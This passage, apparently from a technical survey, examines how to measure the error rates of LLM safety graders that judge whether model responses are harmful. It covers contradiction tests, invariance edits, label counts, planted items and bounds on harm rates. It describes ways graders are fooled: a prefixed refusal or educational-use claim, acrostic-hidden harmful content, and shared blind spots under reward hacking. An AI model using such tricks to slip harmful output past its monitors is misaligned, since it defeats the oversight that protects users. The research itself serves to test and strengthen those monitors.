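Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each pair of grader and target. In the first example, labeling 400 randomly chosen responses from the new target would estimate its 10% harm rate to within about three points without using the grader. That would usually be enough to show that 6% is too low. Sampling flagged and passed responses separately, as described earlier, would give the same precision with about 290 labels. At that rate, a benchmark of eight models would need about 2,300 labels, and each new version of a model would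 need its own set. The labels reveal mistakes shared by the grader and the target only if the annotators do not make them too, so labeling technical instructions may require experts.

Giving the grader more information can reduce errors caused by missing information. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three graders whether statements were faithful to a source document. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it, where guessing would give 50%. Showing the document helped more than using a grader that cost over ten times as much. In another test, the most relevant 11% of the source was nearly as useful as all of it.

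A reference answer is less dependable than a source. Kumar and colleagues found that reference answers helped on questions with a single correct answer. On news summaries, where many answers are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary undid 82% of the precision gained from providing the article. Dangerous instructions are probably more like the summaries, since a procedure can often work in several ways and a grader might pass a working version that differs from the reference. Letting the grader search for evidence may not be enough either. In the test by Wu and colleagues, web search barely changed how many flawed answers the grader flagged with the plain prompt, and only checking every step made a clear difference.

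The easiest precaution is to choose a grader from another model family, which avoids the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model checked a Qwen model's work for four kinds of bias, and GPT-4o was a better checker than a Qwen model on three of them. The best outside model varied with the kind of bias.

But a grader from a different family may still make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine graders showed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing families did not make graders' errors independent when they all used the same prompt. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, small models from the same family were not detectably more alike in their errors than the rest. A low CAPA score between grader and target is therefore a better reason to choose a grader than a different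 developer, provided the score was measured on questions that resemble the evaluation. Even then, the score does not measure the grader's sensitivity on that target.

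## Which errors can be exposed without any human label?

A grader that contradicts itself, or changes its verdict after an irrelevant edit, has made a mistake, whatever the correct label is. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the grader's error rate but no useful maximum, because a grader that is always wrong in the same way never contradicts itself. Planted items, which researchers write to be harmful or safe, can expose some of these consistent errors, but a grader's error rate on them may differ from its error rate on natural responses.

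### Contradictions between claims

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use contradictions to measure errors that two models share. They define false agreement as both models accepting the same false claim. In a safety evaluation, the false claim could be that a harmful response is safe. If the two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, the rate of false agreement is

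p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that unrelated errors would produce, and the second is the overlap due to correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models would accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.28, which is typical of the study's results, they would accept 2.3%. The most they could accept together is 5%, the error rate of the better model.

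Calculating how often two models make the same error requires labels, so Gorbett and colleagues look for a lower limit that can be calculated without them. They pair each claim with its complement so that exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they have made the same error, whichever claim is false. The consistency floor is the share of claim pairs for which this happens.

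Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those, both models also accept the true claim, and the contradiction shows that they share an error. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and can't be distinguished from correct ones without labels. The consistency floor is therefore 6%, while the actual rate of false agreement is 10%.

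Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They read each model's judgement both from its text output and from linear probes on its internal activations. The share of false agreement that the floor certified depended heavily on the method.

| Source of the judgement | Share of false agreement certified |
|---|---|
| Text outputs | 71–98% |
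| Text outputs, adjusted for a bias towards "yes" | 30–78% |
| Probes trained on both claims of each pair | 5–77% |
| Probes trained on one claim of each pair | 20–98% |

The ranges cover four datasets, and on the three harder ones the probes trained on both claims reached only 5–39%. This training pushes a probe to give opposite answers to the two claims, so it seldom contradicts itself even when it is wrong. The text outputs tended to contradict themselves. A model that answers "yes" to almost everything accepts both claims in most pairs, which makes its errors easy to expose. The floor therefore works best on graders like this, which few people would want to use. Even so, it certified some shared errors that agreement-based methods can miss. On one dataset, the Dawid–Skene estimate was below the measured false agreement for most pairs of models.

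Pairing models from different families barely reduced false agreement. With one kind of probe, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, although the average error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another kind, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the rest depends on how accurate each model is. Individual pairs had false agreement rates from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

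One could adapt Gorbett and colleagues' method to safety verdicts, which they did not test, by asking a grader in separate calls whether a response gives harmful help and whether it is free of harmful help. Exactly one answer should be "yes". Suppose two graders judge 1,000 responses, and both answer "yes" to both questions on 30 of them and "no" to both on another 10. Both graders then answered the same question wrongly on at least 40 responses, or 4%.

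This doesn't mean that 4% of the published verdicts are wrong, because the published figure uses only the answers to the first question, and the mistake may be in the answer to the second. The method also misses blind spots that graders share. Two graders that can't decode a cipher will both say that the response gives no harmful help and that it is free of harmful help, and these answers are consistent even if the response is harmful. The guarantee also fails for borderline responses if the rubric allows both answers or neither.

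### What a changed verdict implies

An invariance test keeps the question the same and changes something else that should not affect the verdict. If two versions of an item have the same correct label and a grader flags only one of them, exactly one of its verdicts is wrong.

Let e₁ and e₂ be the grader's error rates on the two versions, b the share of items on which it is wrong both times, and F the flip rate, meaning the share on which its verdict changes. Then

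F = e₁ + e₂ − 2b,

so the average of the two error rates is F/2 + b. A flip rate of 8% means an average error rate of at least 4%. The true average could be much higher, because the flip rate contains no information about b.

Suppose one grader is wrong on 4% of items in each version but never on the same item in both, so its flip rate is 8%. Another grader is wrong on 20% of items in each version, including 18% that it gets wrong in both, so its flip rate is only 4% even though its error rate is five times as high.

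Grading more equivalent versions of an item can raise the minimum number of errors. If a grader flags seven of ten versions and passes three, at least three of the ten verdicts are wrong. One can average this minimum over all items, but it may understate the errors because the majority verdict may be wrong.

The simplest invariance test is to run the grader twice on the same input and see whether its verdict flips. Researchers often subtract this flip rate from the flip rate for an edited input to isolate the effect of the edit. A minimum error rate should instead be calculated from the total flip rate, because at least one verdict is wrong even when the flip is random.

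### Adding text to the response

The calculation assumes that the edit leaves the correct label unchanged. Eiras and colleagues had a person check this when they turned responses into stories. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that checking by adding a fixed passage before or after a response without changing the response itself. It tests nine such passages on 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals, with eight graders. The table gives the share of correctly flagged harmful responses that a grader passed after a passage was added.

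| Grader | Repeat calls that disagreed | After adding a brief refusal | After adding a claim of educational use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o-mini flagged 291 of the 300 harmful responses in their original form, a sensitivity of 97% by the benchmark's labels. Its sensitivity fell to about 78% when the brief refusal was placed before each response. Taking the majority of three calls barely helped, as 18.2% of the verdicts still changed. A shorter grading prompt that told the same model to ignore tone and framing reduced the share of changed verdicts from 19.9% to 1.7%.

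Some additions instead exposed errors in the original verdicts. When a moralising paragraph followed the response, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 harmful responses that it had previously passed and still flagged all those it had flagged before.

People also checked 100 of the flips across seven graders and confirmed that the new verdict was wrong in 90. In the other 10, the benchmark had listed the response as a refusal, but it contained usable harmful content. The graders had passed these responses at first and flagged them only after the addition, so the original verdict was wrong. Each of the 100 flips therefore included one wrong verdict, as the formula implies, but people had to determine which one it was.

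### Rewording the policy

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) instead reworded the safety policy that graders applied to up to 500 recorded runs of AI agents. Three annotators certified that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning, including its scope, exceptions and burden of proof. This takes human work, but people check the policies rather than label the responses.

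The table shows how far each rewrite raised the flip rate above the rate for identical repeat calls.

| Grader | Repeat calls that disagreed | Restructured sentences | Substituted words | Moved exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | +3.5 | +1.1 | +6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | +1.2 | +0.6 | +9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | +10.4 | +5.8 | +6.6 |
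| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

Weng and colleagues report that moving exceptions to the front of the policy flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts above noise. They give this as the maximum for any rewording, although their results for Gemini 3 Flash include a figure of 10.4%. Including noise, DeepSeek-V3.2's total flip rate was about 14%. If one verdict in each flipped pair is wrong, its average error rate over the two wordings was at least 7%. That minimum applies to this set of runs, which deliberately included many ambiguous cases where it may be unclear whether either verdict is an error.

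They also calculated what share of all flips fell on unambiguous cases after a rewrite that kept the policy's meaning. For the four smaller graders, the share was 18–43%. They call these figures an upper bound because moving an exception may change which rule seems most important. Without the rewrites that moved an exception, the range was 15.1–34.4%.

These are percentages of flips, not of verdicts, so a grader that seldom flips can still have a high one. For GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable grader tested, the figure was 31%, even though rewording caused no more flips than repeating the same call. Random error on clear cases could explain all of it. The flip rates are more informative than the paper's summary score, which rates this grader "fragile" almost entirely because of that 31%.

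### Generating tests automatically

The edits used to test a grader need to suit what it scores. Extra detail, for example, should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) automates the choice of edits with an agent running on Claude Opus 5. The agent reads a grader's instructions, works out which changes should affect the score and in which direction, and writes test cases. One test for a toxicity grader adds belittling remarks without swear words to a neutral text, an edit that should not lower the toxicity score.

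SANE proposed 133 kinds of test across five graders, one of which grades toxicity. A panel of GPT-5.2 calls judged that 108 suited the grader's purpose and that 77 of those also had mostly valid test cases. Of these 77, 31 exposed at least one fault. The Judge Reliability Harness, the RAND tool with a fixed set of edits, produced 21 valid kinds of test. Ten of them exposed a fault, but none found one in the toxicity grader.

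A single failure in up to ten cases counts as a fault, so the 31 out of 77 is not an error rate. A grader that failed 5% of cases at random would show a fault in about 40% of ten-case tests, the same share SANE found. The GPT-5.2 panel judged only about 57% of the candidate cases valid, and any invalid case it accepted could look like a grader's mistake.

SANE did better at comparing graders. Its ranking of 11 models on faithfulness to a source correlated at 0.85 with their ranking on a human-labelled benchmark, compared with 0.10 for the RAND tool. Ludwick and Hsiao did not run this comparison for toxicity.

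### Consistent but wrong

A grader that rates every response safe will pass every invariance test. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found something close to this in regulated fields such as finance. Six graders judged 300 responses in English and in five machine translations. For each grader, the table shows how often its safety verdicts matched across languages, alongside Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does.

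| Grader | Matching verdicts | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.0% | undefined |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.8% | 0.29 |
| Command-A | 98.7% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.1% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 |

GPT-4o-mini gave every response the same safety verdict, so it was perfectly consistent, but its alpha can't be calculated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the fewest matches but the highest alpha, because it used both verdicts often. It judged most of the English responses unsafe, reasoning that a language model should not give such advice, while the other graders mostly called them safe. Neither measure shows which reading of the rubric was right.

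The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the responses, and again found many matching verdicts but much lower alphas for safety. Some of the changed verdicts may be legitimate, since the edits included strengthening or weakening a recommendation, which could turn cautious financial advice into reckless advice.

An invariance test therefore needs a companion test in which the verdict ought to change. When Weng and colleagues switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. For every grader, real policy changes flipped at least three times as many verdicts as meaningless rewording did, which contradicts Weng and colleagues' conclusion that graders respond about as strongly to both. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that stability under irrelevant changes and sensitivity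 to relevant ones are independent properties. On scales from 0 to 1, the most stable graders they tested averaged 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for sensitivity.

Repeating the same call can also be misleading. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave identical scores on repeated calls 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but Qwen's scores tracked human ratings better. Norman and colleagues found that graders with very repeatable verdicts often had a severe position bias, meaning they favoured an answer because of where it appeared in the prompt. Swapping the order of the answers would expose this bias.

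### Counting the labels

How often a grader uses each label can reveal a problem even without an invariance test. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight graders sort the same 900 responses into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The share labeled as compliance, the jailbreak's goal, ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across graders.

A gap this large proves that at least one grader is inaccurate, provided that each response has a correct label. Suppose two graders both have a sensitivity and specificity of at least x, and a fraction θ of the responses are harmful. Each grader must then flag at least xθ of the responses and at most θ + (1 − x)(1 − θ), which equals xθ + (1 − x). Their flagged rates can therefore differ by at most 1 − x. If compliance counts as harmful, as it does here, the 23.8-point gap means that at least one grader has a sensitivity or specificity of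 76.2% or lower.

This is a simple case of the method in Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025). The method goes through every possible number of correct labels and checks whether all the graders could meet a chosen standard. If they could not meet it under any of these possibilities, at least one grader has failed. In the paper's example, GPT-4 and a panel of people judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 called ten pairs a tie, and the panel called three. Together with the counts for the other verdicts, this proves that GPT-4 and the panel could not both be more than 50% accurate on each kind of verdict. The method never raises a false alarm if a correct answer key exists, but it does not identify which grader failed.

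Agreement with a trusted grader can hide the same problem. Bin Safi compared the graders with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reference on another set of 900 responses from Gemma 3 12B.

| Grader | Refusal | Evasion | Compliance | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 637 | 196 | 67 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 |

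Llama-3.1-8B never used the compliance label, yet it agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the responses. Labelling every response a refusal would have given 71.6% agreement. Of the 128 responses that the reference labelled compliant, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 96 as evasion and 32 as refusals. Many of the jailbreaks asked for a story or a historical account, and the rubric mentions fiction and educational overviews as signs of evasion. Small graders seem to have relied on those signs even when the response contained the harmful content.

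Bin Safi uses the counts to flag a grader as suspect if it gives a label at most a third as often as another grader that gives that label to at least 10% of responses. The revised rule compares the grader with the one that uses the label second most often, and excludes comparators that don't agree with the reference more often than they would by always giving the reference's most common label. These changes prevent one grader that overuses a label from making the others look suspect. Without them, for example, a small model that called 435 of 900 responses compliant would have caused Llama-3.3-70B to be flagged.

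The second-highest compliance count among the eight graders on the Gemma responses was 164, so the cutoff, one third of that count, was about 55. Llama-3.1-8B (0), Gemma-2-9B (8) and Qwen3-8B (51) fell below it, and Llama-3.3-70B (67) did not. The choice of one third is somewhat arbitrary, since four more compliance labels would have put Qwen3-8B above the cutoff.

Human labels supported the suspicion that compliance was being undercounted. In a small sample weighted to represent the full set, people judged 28.2% of the Gemma responses compliant, while the reference grader judged 14.9% compliant. The effective sample size was only 33, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that the reference grader also missed compliant responses.

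The rule's main weakness is that it does not apply when harm is rare. On another set of 900 responses, no grader labelled more than 8.6% compliant, so the rule flagged no grader. Yet Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 2 of the 41 responses that the reference labelled compliant. Most safety evaluations of well-trained models would probably fall below the 10% requirement too. Similar counts also don't prove that graders are accurate, since a grader's misses and wrong flags can cancel out and all the graders may undercount the same label.

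### Planted items

Exposing an error that every grader makes consistently requires items with known labels. Researchers can create these without annotators by writing responses to be harmful or safe, or by inserting a known fault into a correct answer. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) presents a benchmark of Chinese safety questions in which each response's label follows from the rules used to construct it. All seven graders missed most of the harmful messages hidden in acrostics. Comparing the graders' verdicts with each other would not have exposed the responses they all missed.

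A planted set also needs safe items. On three kinds of prompt in the same benchmark, the grader PolyGuard flagged at least 98.6% of the safe responses, so its apparent success at finding harmful ones was very weak evidence that it could tell the two apart. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) planted 553 faults in the evidence for research claims, and two LLM graders found 61.8% and 57.7% of them. Neither grader raised a false alarm on 19 sound examples, but with so few examples, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 15%.

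The error rate also depends on how hard the items are. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes 210 constructed answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points. When an answer omitted a point, it often included a similar but different statement. On the answers it graded successfully, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present. Graders from the same family had made almost no errors on an earlier, easier set. Neither set gives the grader's error rate on natural answers, which may be easier or harder.

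Planted errors can differ from natural ones in other ways. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 83.7% of LLM-written programs for student work, but the LLM's errors were cleaner and less varied than those of real students, so items can look realistic and still be unrepresentative. Many test sets, including the one in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), also plant only one error per item. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared trading records containing one fault with matched records containing two. One model's chance of reporting a particular fault fell from 93% to 30% when the record contained a second. This matters most for rubrics that score several harms separately, since a grader needs to find only one harm to judge a response harmful overall.

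How researchers build test items can make errors easier to detect. *PARALLAX* (2026) examined six test sets for detecting false statements by language models. In four of them, the prompt contained both the correct and the false answer, so a detector could succeed by using the prompt's wording. A safety grader could similarly learn to recognise the style of planted responses.

Results on planted errors sometimes carry over to real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector only on errors planted in peer reviews, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector flagged all 20 reviews that contained genuine errors, but it also flagged 22.1% of the others, or about 250, so fewer than one in ten of its flags was correct.

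Using planted items to correct a published harm rate can make the corrected rate too low if the grader catches planted harm more often than natural harm. Suppose a grader has a specificity of 95% and catches 95% of planted harmful responses but only 60% of natural ones. If 4% of natural responses are harmful, it flags 7.2% of all natural responses. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the 95% sensitivity measured on planted items, then gives a harm rate of 2.4% instead of 4%.

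One compromise is to get a model to produce real errors under conditions that make them likely. *Mycelium* (2026) calls such data semi-natural and gives the example of withholding information a model needs to answer a question. *SysAdmin* ran a similar test by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power in 40 runs. The model chose its own actions, so the runs were probably closer to natural behaviour than a written script would be, but probably no closer to the behaviour of a model that hides its power-seeking.

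## What can be concluded when independence is not assumed?

If graders' errors may be related in any way, their verdicts alone cannot narrow down the harm rate at all. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this and shows that some outside knowledge of a grader's accuracy is enough to turn its flagged rate into a range for the harm rate. The range is often wide, but it can still be enough to make some decisions. Ranking models by their harm rates requires less outside knowledge than estimating those rates.

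### Every harm rate fits the verdicts

Suppose graders A and B from the section on agreement have judged 10,000 responses. The table groups the responses by the graders' verdicts, with counts rounded to the nearest ten, and gives two ways of dividing each group into harmful and safe.

| Verdicts | Responses | Harmful, if the harm rate is 10% | Harmful, if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 340 | 34 | 306 |
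| Only A flags | 460 | 46 | 414 |
| Only B flags | 980 | 98 | 882 |
| Neither flags | 8,220 | 822 | 7,398 |

Both divisions fit the verdicts perfectly. The proof does the same for any harm rate and any number of graders:

1. Let P(v) be the share of responses with verdict pattern v, such as "only A flags". With unlimited data, these shares are all that one can learn from the verdicts.
2. Any explanation of the verdicts must satisfy P(v) = θ × Pr(v | harmful) + (1 − θ) × Pr(v | safe) for every pattern.
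3. Suppose that harmful and safe responses get each pattern equally often, so that both probabilities equal P(v). The right-hand side is then θP(v) + (1 − θ)P(v), which equals P(v) whatever θ is.

In this explanation, the graders' verdicts are unrelated to whether a response is harmful. Grader A flags 8% of the harmful responses and 8% of the safe ones. A and B still agree more often than they would by chance, perhaps because both tend to flag alarming words. Conditional independence would rule this out, because two graders whose verdicts were unrelated to harm could then agree only by chance. The Dawid–Skene method can estimate a harm rate because it assumes conditional independence, so its estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.

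Adding graders or prompts does not help, because step 3 works for a list of patterns of any length. Assuming that graders are no worse than chance does not help either, because the graders in step 3 are exactly as good as chance. Chen and colleagues show that it also does not help to assume that harmful responses get at least as many flags on average as safe ones. Requiring graders to be strictly better than chance excludes only the case where they flag harmful and safe responses at exactly the same rate. For example, at a harm rate of 50%, A could still flag 8.5% of harmful responses and 7.5% of safe ones.

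The result also limits how narrow a confidence interval can be. A valid 95% interval must contain the true harm rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is. If the graders ignore harm, their verdicts have the same distribution at a harm rate of 0% as at 100%. Unless that possibility is ruled out, the interval must contain each of these values in at least 95% of samples. It must therefore contain the whole range from 0% to 100% in at least 90% of samples, however many responses the graders have judged. Reporting a narrower interval from verdicts alone relies on a further assumption.

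### Scores and disagreement

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that even fine-grained scores cannot reveal an error common to all graders. Suppose three graders rate the danger of a response at 1, 2 and 3 out of 10. The true danger could be 2, with errors of −1, 0 and +1, or it could be 6, with errors of −5, −4 and −3. In general, the scores stay the same if the true danger is higher for some responses and lower for others, provided every grader's error on each response changes by the opposite amount.

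Disagreement among graders does not reveal such errors either. Suppose each grader's error has a part shared by all graders, with variance 4, and an independent part, with variance 1. With three graders, the average score has an error variance of 4 + 1/3, or about 4.3, but the expected variance of the scores around their average is only about 0.7. With ten graders, the error variance of the average is still 4.1.

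Shared errors do more damage when a developer uses the scores to select responses. A developer who samples many responses and keeps the one that graders rate safest will tend to keep one whose risks they all underrate. For errors without heavy tails, Afrin and Shihab prove that the highest score among K responses overstates that response's quality by at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations of the average error, apart from any constant offset. This bound is 3.0 standard deviations for 100 responses and 4.3 for 10,000.

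Detecting a shared error therefore requires an outside anchor, such as human labels, or some further assumption. But with only one anchor, the anchor's own errors look exactly like errors that the graders share. If the shared error has a variance of 4 and the human labels add independent noise with a variance of 2, the shared variance measured against those labels will be 6. Two anchors with unrelated errors solve this problem. Measuring the graders' errors against each anchor separately and taking the covariance between the two sets of measurements cancels out the anchors' noise. Afrin and Shihab consider this most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate grader.

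### What the counts can rule out

Some combinations of error rates are impossible, even though every harm rate remains possible. Corrada-Emmanuel's alarms, mentioned earlier, list the possible ones. Suppose a grader flags 4 of 10 responses. Between 0 and 4 of the flagged responses are harmful, and between 0 and 6 of the passed ones are, so there are 5 × 7 = 35 possible combinations. If we didn't know how many responses the grader flagged, there would be 286.

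Now suppose a second grader flags 7 of the same 10 responses, and we require every grader to have sensitivity and specificity of at least 80%. The table gives the best rates each grader could have for each possible number of harmful responses.

| Harmful responses | Grader 1 (4 flags): sensitivity, specificity | Grader 2 (7 flags): sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100%, 86% | 100%, 43% |
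| 4 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 50% |
| 5 | 80%, 100% | 100%, 60% |
| 6 | 67%, 100% | 100%, 75% |
| 7 | 57%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 8 | 50%, 100% | 88%, 100% |

At least one grader falls short of the standard in every row. The same is true if fewer than 3 or more than 8 responses are harmful. The alarm therefore goes off, as it would for any standard above 67%. The alarm does not show which grader is at fault, since grader 1 could be perfect if 4 responses are harmful and grader 2 could be perfect if 7 are.

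If both graders had flagged the same 4 responses, there would be no alarm, even if those 4 were safe and 4 others were harmful, which would give both graders a sensitivity of zero. If they had each flagged 4 responses but never the same one, comparing their verdicts response by response would raise an alarm, though their separate counts would not. The graders would disagree on 8 responses, so they would have made at least 8 errors in 20 verdicts, while graders that met the standard could make at most 4 between them.

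A grader can also be worse than an alarm indicates. In the comparison between GPT-4 and a panel of people on 25 pairs of chatbot answers, any accuracy standard above 46% would have raised the alarm. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the worst accuracy on any type of verdict was about 14%, measured against the votes of human experts.

The alarm assumes that an answer key exists. If the rubric allows more than one reasonable answer, graders may set it off without making mistakes. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes applying the method to human annotators too, by reporting the highest accuracy they could have given how often they disagree. For instance, if two annotators disagree on 20% of responses, their average error rate is at least 10%.

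### From minimum accuracy to a range

The proof that any harm rate is possible allowed for the graders being useless. If we know that a grader has a sensitivity of at least a and a specificity of at least b, we can rule that out. Chen and colleagues derive the remaining range of harm rates from the identity p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp).

The harm rate is highest if no flags are wrong and the grader catches as little harm as its minimum sensitivity allows. Then p = θa, so θ cannot exceed p/a. It is lowest if the grader catches all the harm and wrongly flags as many safe responses as its minimum specificity allows. Then p = θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b), which gives θ = (p + b − 1)/b. The harm rate therefore satisfies

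(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a,

with zero as the lower limit if the formula gives a negative number, and 100% as the upper limit if p/a is larger. With a flagged rate of 8%, a = 0.70 and b = 0.95, the harm rate lies between 0.03/0.95 = 3.2% and 0.08/0.70 = 11.4%. Nothing in this calculation concerns how one grader's errors relate to another's.

| Minimum specificity | Lowest harm rate | Minimum sensitivity | Highest harm rate |
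|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 50% | 16.0% |
| 92% | 0% | 60% | 13.3% |
| 95% | 3.2% | 70% | 11.4% |
| 98% | 6.1% | 90% | 8.9% |

The lower limit reaches zero at b = 0.92, because wrong flags on 8% of safe responses would account for every flag. The table also shows that overstating the grader's specificity can put the lower limit above the true harm rate. In the running example, the grader's true specificity is 95% and the harm rate is 4%, but someone who claimed a specificity of at least 98% would conclude that the harm rate was at least 6.1%.

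For a single harmful-or-safe verdict, only more information can narrow this range. For example, if we know that the grader wrongly flags at least 3% of safe responses, its specificity is at most 97%, and the highest possible harm rate falls from 11.4% to 0.05/0.67 = 7.5%. We can establish this limit on specificity by labelling safe responses, without having to find harmful ones.

Repeated verdicts can also narrow the range if the evaluator keeps the number of flags for each item, not just the average. Chen and colleagues simulate a grader that judges each item five times, on a set where 65% of the items are positive. If the grader flags positive items at least 70% of the time and passes negative items at least 70% of the time, the average alone puts the share of positive items between 38.3% and 81.2%. The upper end would require 18.8% of items to be negative and have no flags, but only 11.8%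 of items have none. The lower end would require 38.3% of items to have five flags, but only 20.7% do. Using the full distribution of flag counts gives a range of 47.9% to 78.4%, which is 29% narrower.

Sometimes no harm rate satisfies all the stated minimums, so at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose a second grader flags 30% of the responses in the example and is also said to have a specificity of at least 95%. The harm rate would then have to be at least 26%, but the first grader's minimum sensitivity limits it to at most 11.4%.

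### Trusting unanimous verdicts

Another way to bound the harm rate is to rely only on verdicts there is good reason to trust. Suppose three graders unanimously flag 3% of responses and unanimously pass 88%. If at least 90% of the unanimously flagged responses are harmful, the harm rate is at least 2.7%. If at least 99% of the unanimously passed responses are safe, then at least 87.1% of all responses are safe, and the harm rate is at most 12.9%. The graders split on the other 9%, which could all be harmful or all be safe, so labelling some of those responses is the obvious way to narrow the range.

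A direct limit on how often all the graders miss the same harmful response also gives an upper bound on the harm rate. If all three graders miss at most 10% of harmful responses, then at least 90% of harmful responses are among the 12% of all responses that at least one grader flagged. The harm rate is therefore at most 12%/0.9, or 13.3%.

Graders can agree on the same mistake, so people have to check how far to trust unanimous verdicts. Chen and colleagues use verdicts from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 on 1,000 items from a toxicity dataset, 65% of which experts judged toxic. Their figures imply that when all three models flagged an item, it was toxic 92% of the time. But 27% of the items that none of them flagged were toxic too. Given these two rates, the unanimous verdicts only show that between 17% and 74% of all the items are toxic.

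### Keeping track of which grader said what

The same dataset shows what is lost by storing only the number of graders that flagged each item. The first three rows of the table use each model's own sensitivity and specificity as its minimums. The last row uses averages, because model-specific minimums can't be applied to a count of flags.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged rate | Range for the toxicity rate |
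|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 87.1% | 56.2% | 49.7–70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66.2% | 84.9% | 48.3% | 39.1–73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 34.5% | 86.3% | 27.2% | 15.6–78.9% |
| Average of the three | 60.1% | 86.1% | 43.9% | 34.8–73.1% |

The true rate must lie in all three models' ranges, so with named verdicts it is between 49.7% and 70.7%. With counts, the range is 34.8% to 73.1%, nearly twice as wide. The narrower range is GPT-4's own, and the other two models did not narrow it further, even when Chen and colleagues used the full pattern of verdicts. Named verdicts gave a narrower range than counts because they kept the best grader's verdicts separate from those of the two worse ones.

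Those figures were calculated as if the sensitivities and specificities measured on a sample were exact. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with lower confidence limits, the range widened to 46.8% to 74.4%. The 1,000 expert labels alone would give a much narrower estimate of the toxicity rate, 65% give or take three points. The method is more useful for items without labels, but only the counts were stored for the other 28,194 items in the dataset, and the range for those was 55.4% to 100%.

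A compromise is to keep the three-grader equations from the section on agreement but assume a limit on how far shared errors can move the results. In a simulated example from Ameur and colleagues, the equations gave a rate of 50.2% when the true rate was 52.5%. Allowing for the amount of dependence in the simulation gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. The limit on dependence can't be estimated from the same three graders' verdicts, so Ameur and colleagues suggest taking it from human labels or from tests with altered items, or fixing a range in advance. If no limit can be justified, they recommend showing how the estimate changes as the assumed dependence grows.

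### Ranking models without knowing their rates

Someone choosing between two target models may only need to know which is less harmful. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies when unlabelled scores are enough to tell. For harmful-or-safe verdicts, one grader is sufficient if it is better than chance and has the same sensitivity and specificity for every target. The flagged rate is then p = (1 − Sp) + θJ, where θ is the harm rate, Sp is specificity, and J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Since Sp and J are the same for every target and J is positive, the target with the higher flagged rate also has the higher harm rate.

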